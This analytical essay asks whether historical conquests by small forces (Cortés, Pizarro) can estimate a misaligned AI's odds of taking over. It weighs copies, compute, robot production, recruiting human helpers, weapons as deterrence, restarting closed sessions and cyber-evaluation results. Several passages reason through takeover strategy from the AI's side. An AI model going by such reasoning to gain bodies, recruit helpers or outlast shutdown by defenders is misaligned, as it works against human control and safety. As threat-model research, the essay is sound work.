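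Humanoids are harder to make than small drones. Each one has 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer now produced went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 million to 10 million plausible.

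Making 10 million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. An AI could hardly do this in secret, but it might not have to if people wanted the robots for themselves, since few would then see a reason to stop it.

Fast growth also doesn't favour the AI unless the AI controls the new machines. If people's robots and the AI's robots both double every year, the ratio between them stays the same. A head start matters more, since at that rate a side that begins two years earlier has four times the production.

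### Two ways to combine thinking and machines

An AI could have an enormous amount of thinking and very few machines, so its strength depends on how well one makes up for the other. Let T be the amount of thinking on one side, measured in people's worth of mental work, and M the number of bodies it commands, whether robots or human helpers, measured in people's worth of physical work. One possibility is that every plan needs both in equal amounts:

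force = the smaller of T and M

Any thinking beyond what the machines can carry out is then useless. Another possibility is that more of one can make up for less of the other:

force = √(T × M)

Under this rule, a side with a quarter as many machines as its opponent can match it by doing four times as much thinking. A side with no machines has no force under either rule.

Suppose the human side has 5 billion people's worth of both thinking and bodies, so its force is 5 billion under both rules. The AI has 500 million people's worth of thinking but only 50,000 bodies. The last two columns give the AI's force relative to the human side's.

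| The AI's position | Thinking (T) | Bodies (M) | If the scarcer one sets the limit | If one can replace the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 million | 50,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| With 100 times the thinking | 50 billion | 50,000 | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100 |
| With 100 times the bodies | 500 million | 5 million | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100 |

At the start, the two rules differ by a factor of 100 on how badly outnumbered the same AI is. They also imply different strategies. Under the first rule, more chips would be a waste, so the AI should put all its effort into gaining bodies. Under the second, a hundredfold increase in chips is as good as a hundredfold increase in bodies.

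The first rule fits short periods better. If an AI has to hold a building tonight with 20 robots, a million more copies planning the defence will add very little. Carl Shulman made a related point about AI research in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that as computers multiply, any other inputs the work needs eventually become a bottleneck.

Over a few years, thinking can partly replace machines. Better control software gets more out of the same hardware. Denain and Rivière mention robots that perform high-precision tasks with only simple grippers, which suggests that expensive hands are less necessary than they seem. An AI can also use its thinking to earn money to buy machines, or to design ones that are easier to make.

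Binder gives a reason to think that a shortage of human workers would limit an AI less than the first rule implies. If robots can do all but one task in 20, the workers who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before there are too few people. He expects the last tasks to be automated by then. His argument assumes that workers are willing to move, which is reasonable in a booming economy but much less so in a war against the AI.

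Persuasion could change the result faster than manufacturing. In the example, the AI reaches 5 million bodies if it wins over one working-age person in a thousand. That would barely weaken the human side, but by the first rule it would make the AI 100 times as strong. This assumes the helpers do whatever the AI asks, and most would do much less.

### Why some weapons make the count misleading

Both rules treat machines as if each did about as much as a person, but some weapons do far more than others. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo in one night. That August, a single bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima with one atomic bomb, so the number of aircraft was a poor guide to how much damage each raid did.

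Counting machines works even less well for biological weapons, because an infection can spread from person to person with no further equipment. Karnofsky mentions such weapons several times in his post, and he also repeats Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI might invent weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to overpower human militaries. If Bostrom is right, a small workshop could matter more than 5 million factory robots, though nobody can say how many machines an AI would need for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

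A destructive weapon still can't guard a power station or repair a transformer, as an army can, and an AI that killed the people who maintain its data centres would face the sceptic's objection. But the AI may not have to use the weapon. Karnofsky notes that many relatively small countries are dangerous enough to make others hesitate to attack them, and thinks an AI's headquarters could protect itself the same way. The AI could then keep buying computers and building robots while its opponents argued about what to do.

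The AI would first have to get such a weapon. Governments guard existing ones and generally require several people to act before anyone can use them. An AI that took over every computer at a missile base might still need two officers to turn their keys.

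## Why does a historical force ratio not convert into a figure for an AI?

Suppose a misaligned model takes over 10% of the AI chips that could ship through 2027 and can use all of them for its own plans. Li and Bye estimate that it could run 3.3 million to 17 million copies at once, or one for every 470 to 2,400 people. Because the copies never stop, they would work as many hours as 14 million to 72 million full-time employees. The rest of the world would have nine times as much compute, and the AI would directly control no robots, vehicles or weapons.

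| Force | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pizarro's 168 men | Everyone in the Inca empire | 1 to 30,000 or worse |
| Cortés's 500 men in 1519 | Everyone in the Aztec empire | About 1 to 10,000 |
| Cortés's 500 men in 1519 | The troops of Tenochtitlan | About 1 to 1,000 |
| The Spaniards at the siege in 1521 | The Aztec warriors | 1 to 80, up to 1 to 300 |
| The Spaniards and their allies at the siege | The Aztec warriors | Between 1 to 3.7 and 2.5 to 1 |
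| The AI's copies | Everyone in the world | 1 to 470, up to 1 to 2,400 |
| The AI's working hours | All 5 billion people of working age, if they work full time | 1 to 70, up to 1 to 360 |
| The AI's chips | Everyone else's AI chips | 1 to 9 |
| The AI's machines | Everyone else's machines | None against all of them |

Kokotajlo gives no population for the Inca empire but calls it much bigger than the Aztec empire, so Pizarro's ratio is based on an assumed Inca population of at least five million.

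If we count heads against whole populations, the AI has much better odds than Cortés or Pizarro. Each copy faces 4 to 21 times fewer people than each of Cortés's men did. In working hours, the AI is about as outnumbered as the Spaniards at the siege. In compute, it does far better than those Spaniards but worse than the whole army they fought in, which was about as large as the enemy's. If we count machines, it is weaker than Pizarro, who had 168 armed men.

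The conversion fails just as badly in the other direction, because the answer depends on what we count. Suppose a capable force can beat Cortés's odds of 1 to 10,000. To face the same odds, an AI would need 800,000 copies if we count heads, or about 120,000 if we count working hours, since each copy works as long as 4.2 employees. If we count compute, it would need one ten-thousandth of the chips, which is enough to run 3,300 to 17,000 copies. If we count machines, it would need 500,000 robots or human helpers, and copies could not replace them.

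We also have to choose a historical ratio, and the conquest of Mexico alone gives very different ones. Odds of 1 to 10,000 correspond to 0.01% of the world's chips, while the middle estimate for the siege, 1.35 defenders to each attacker, corresponds to 43%. Depending on which ratio we choose, the 10% in our example is either a thousand times what the AI needs or less than a quarter of it.

### Minds without bodies

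Pizarro's company had about as many minds as bodies and swords, so one ratio could describe all three. The AI in our scenario has millions of minds and no bodies, so the ratio depends on which of these is counted.

Averaging the AI's shares, as CINC does for countries, doesn't settle the figure, because the result depends on how the shares are weighted. At the top of the range, the AI has 0.2% of the heads, 1.4% of the working hours, 10% of the compute and none of the machines, which averages 2.9%. But the first three shares all describe the same chips, so this average counts the chips three times and the machines once. Combining those three into one average for thinking, and giving it the same weight as machines, lowers the result to 1.9%. Neither set of weights has any evidence behind it, and the two simple rules for combining thinking with machines gave results that differed by a factor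 of 100.

### What counts as a casualty

Lanchester's laws assume that a soldier who is out of action stays out for the rest of the battle. A copy whose session ends can start again, as long as the model file survives and a chip is free. Suppose defenders close k sessions an hour and the AI takes τ hours to replace each one. The number missing at any moment is then

missing copies = k × τ

Suppose an AI has a force of 3.3 million copies, defenders close 10,000 sessions an hour, and each replacement takes six minutes. Over a week the defenders would close about 1.7 million sessions, so by the usual way of counting casualties they would have destroyed more than half the army. But only 1,000 copies would be missing at a time, so the army's strength would be down by only 0.03%.

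A restarted copy loses whatever it had worked out but not saved. This hardly matters for a copy that sends emails, but it could ruin a long piece of research. The people on the other side cannot be restarted, so losing one copy is never equivalent to losing one person.

Losing a chip is much more like losing a soldier, except that the number of copies lost with it depends on the chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives benchmark results in which one GB300 chip runs 57.5 agents at once, while an older H200 runs 1.4. Destroying 10,000 chips would therefore remove 575,000 copies if they were GB300s, but 14,000 if they were H200s. Cutting off a megawatt of electricity would stop about 61,000 agents on the newer chips, or 2,600 on the older ones, but they could all restart when the power returned.

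Destroyed chips would be hard to replace. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. An AI could not easily find another supplier, so it would mostly have to rent or seize chips that these companies had already sold.

So the same AI force is almost indestructible if we count sessions and quite fragile if we count hardware. An army of 3.3 million soldiers is neither, because nobody can bring back its dead or remove all of it by switching off a few buildings.

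### A count that is out of date by the evening

An AI can change its numbers by loading a different model, whereas Cortés had to march to the coast, win a battle and persuade the survivors to join him. With a model that needs less compute, the whole stock of chips in our example could run almost 2 billion agents, so a tenth of it could run about 190 million. The AI's headcount ratio would then improve to about 1 to 42, from between 1 to 2,400 and 1 to 470, on the same chips.

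However, most of that new army would be someone else's model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which might not share the misaligned model's goals. The extra copies would resemble hired workers more than soldiers. The AI could avoid this by training a smaller model to share its goals, but it would need to know how to do that reliably, which human developers don't yet.

The ratio also changes even if the AI does nothing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an AI that starts with 10% of this capacity and neither gains nor loses any has 5% after seven months and 3% after a year. The ratio of its capacity to everyone else's falls from 1:9 to 1:32. The enemies of a sixteenth-century army would not have tripled in number while it spent a year in camp.

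A force ratio for an AI therefore needs a date and sometimes an hour. Historians can usually leave these out because an army's size on the day of a battle is close to its size the day before.

### Who is on the other side?

The table compares the number of copies with the world's population of eight billion, but few of those people could act against an AI in a data centre.

If the opponent is an army, the odds reverse. Karnofsky's comparison implies that the American armed forces have fewer than 3 million members, including reserves, so our AI's copies outnumber them. The ratio is even more lopsided if the opponent is the group of people who could cut off the AI's access in the first hour. If the developer has 200 such employees, each of them faces at least 16,500 copies. But 200 people with access to the power supply may be enough to stop the AI, which is a good reason to distrust the ratio.

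People will also have their own AI systems. In our example, the other 90% of the chips can run nine copies for every copy of the misaligned model. Adding these copies' working hours barely changes the human total, because they equal only 126 million to 648 million full-time employees, compared with 5 billion people. But people might be too slow to take part in a fast conflict inside computer networks. The odds would then be close to 1 to 9, provided the other AI systems were actually working for people.

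In his essay, Kokotajlo also suggests that the conflict could be between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers and wins. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. In this story, the AI's army at the start is a human faction, perhaps a whole country with its soldiers and factories. The AI could win with hardly any chips of its own, and none of the four measures would show how strong it was. It would still have to turn advice into command, and Kokotajlo says only that this happens "somehow".

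### The conquests people remember

Even if the units matched, the famous cases would be less informative than they seem. They show what odds the winners faced, but anyone planning against an AI wants to know how often a force facing given odds wins.

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he picked convenient cases. He replies that three men from the same small region conquered three separate empires or trading systems within a few years, and that dozens of less successful conquerors followed them. He also guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that the period would have a third such story, went looking for one, and first heard of Afonso the morning he began writing.

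Three successes so close together are good evidence that the conquests were not pure luck, and suggest that the Spanish and Portuguese shared some advantage. They are weaker evidence of how often small forces win, because Kokotajlo chose the region and the century knowing that its conquerors had succeeded, and a search for a third conqueror leaves out people who tried and failed.

The success rate of small expeditions depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If we count Cortés and Pizarro along with the six to twelve failed parties in the Americas that Kokotajlo mentioned elsewhere, the rate is between 14% and 25%. If we count only expeditions that reached a great empire, as he prefers, both succeeded, but two cases are too few to predict much from.

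Successful conquests also included defeats. During the conquest of Peru, Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who had escaped from the Spaniards, destroyed four columns of their reinforcements. Those soldiers presumably had much the same weapons as Pizarro's men, and they were fighting the same people, but they no longer had the advantage of surprise. Someone who knew only about the four columns would draw the opposite conclusion about what a few Spaniards could do from someone who knew only about Pizarro's victories.

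### What is left of the lesson

Kokotajlo's conclusion that a small force can occasionally beat a much larger one is ordinal. It depends on which side is larger, not on the exact ratio between them.

Cortés's victory shows that the smaller side can win, even though his force ratio doesn't convert into a figure for an AI. The AI is smaller than humanity as a whole whether we count copies, hours, chips or machines, but having less than half of each doesn't mean it must lose.

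A historical force ratio may not convert into a figure for an AI simply because Cortés had things an AI would lack. Kokotajlo thinks experience mattered a great deal. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. No AI has taken over a country, though Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of experience. It might, but we can't tell from the three conquests, because all three conquerors came from countries with experience of conquest.

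The conquistadors also had time to use their advantages, because the Aztecs could not learn to make steel or breed horses in the two years before their capital fell. Advantages in AI may not last as long. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题*, reports an estimate that models anyone can download usually trail the best ones by four to six months. An AI with a six-month lead would have to win sooner than Cortés did, although it could also work faster.

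Some differences favour the AI. Cortés knew hardly anything about Mexico when he invaded, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about the governments and armies it would face. Kokotajlo adds that the AI might not need new physical technology, because better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, analysing intelligence and persuading people could be enough. Somebody would have to install the software on real drones, but armies are likely to want it.

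He also claims that his conclusion becomes even stronger if he is wrong about the conquistadors' superior cunning, since they would then have won without it. This holds only if no other advantage took the place of cunning. If smallpox or hatred of Aztec rule explains most of the victory, the case is weaker evidence that an AI could win without an epidemic or angry allies. Some people would have reasons to side with an AI, but the Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations before Cortés arrived.

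The conquests therefore show that a conqueror can succeed without starting with more power than everyone else combined. We can't infer from them how likely an AI would be to succeed, or whether having 10% of the chips would make success more likely than having 1%.

### Asking what a force could get done

We can ask which tasks a force could complete, by when and against what resistance, rather than compare the sizes of the two sides. This makes Pizarro's victory look much less mysterious. His 168 men had to seize one man in an afternoon and keep him obedient for several months. The ratio of 1 to 30,000 compares them with an empire of millions, which they never had to defeat in battle.

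Researchers can try this approach on AI now. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had stronger security than the institute's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did when they tried to break in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs.

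| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs could still be partly luck, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than 5%.

The number of copies would not have predicted the results in this table. With a million copies each of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, the headcounts would be equal, but on this task one model failed every time and the other succeeded every time. Compute would have been a poor guide too. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, the best model succeeded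 in every run against a hardened network. If the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, it grew about 1.9-fold over those eight months.

The results are much weaker evidence of how the models would fare against resistance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and that no security staff were watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden from defenders or kept their access. However, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

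Tests with several levels of difficulty can also show where an ability stops. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none at the top level, "Elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what an AI will find hard.

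To judge a takeover this way, we would need results for every task the plan depends on, because the plan will usually fail if even one of those tasks usually fails. Break-ins are among the easiest tasks to test, because a computer can simulate the whole setting. Nobody has a comparable test for keeping a power station running while an army tries to retake it, or for holding an alliance together through a defeat.

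The number of copies still matters for tasks that divide well, such as attacking many networks at once, but it measures only how many such tasks the AI can attempt at the same time.

A task-based assessment is also only as good as its list of tasks. In 1519, an adviser to the Aztec emperor might have correctly concluded that 500 strangers couldn't defeat the army of Tenochtitlan in the field, but failed to consider whether they could take the emperor hostage in his own palace.
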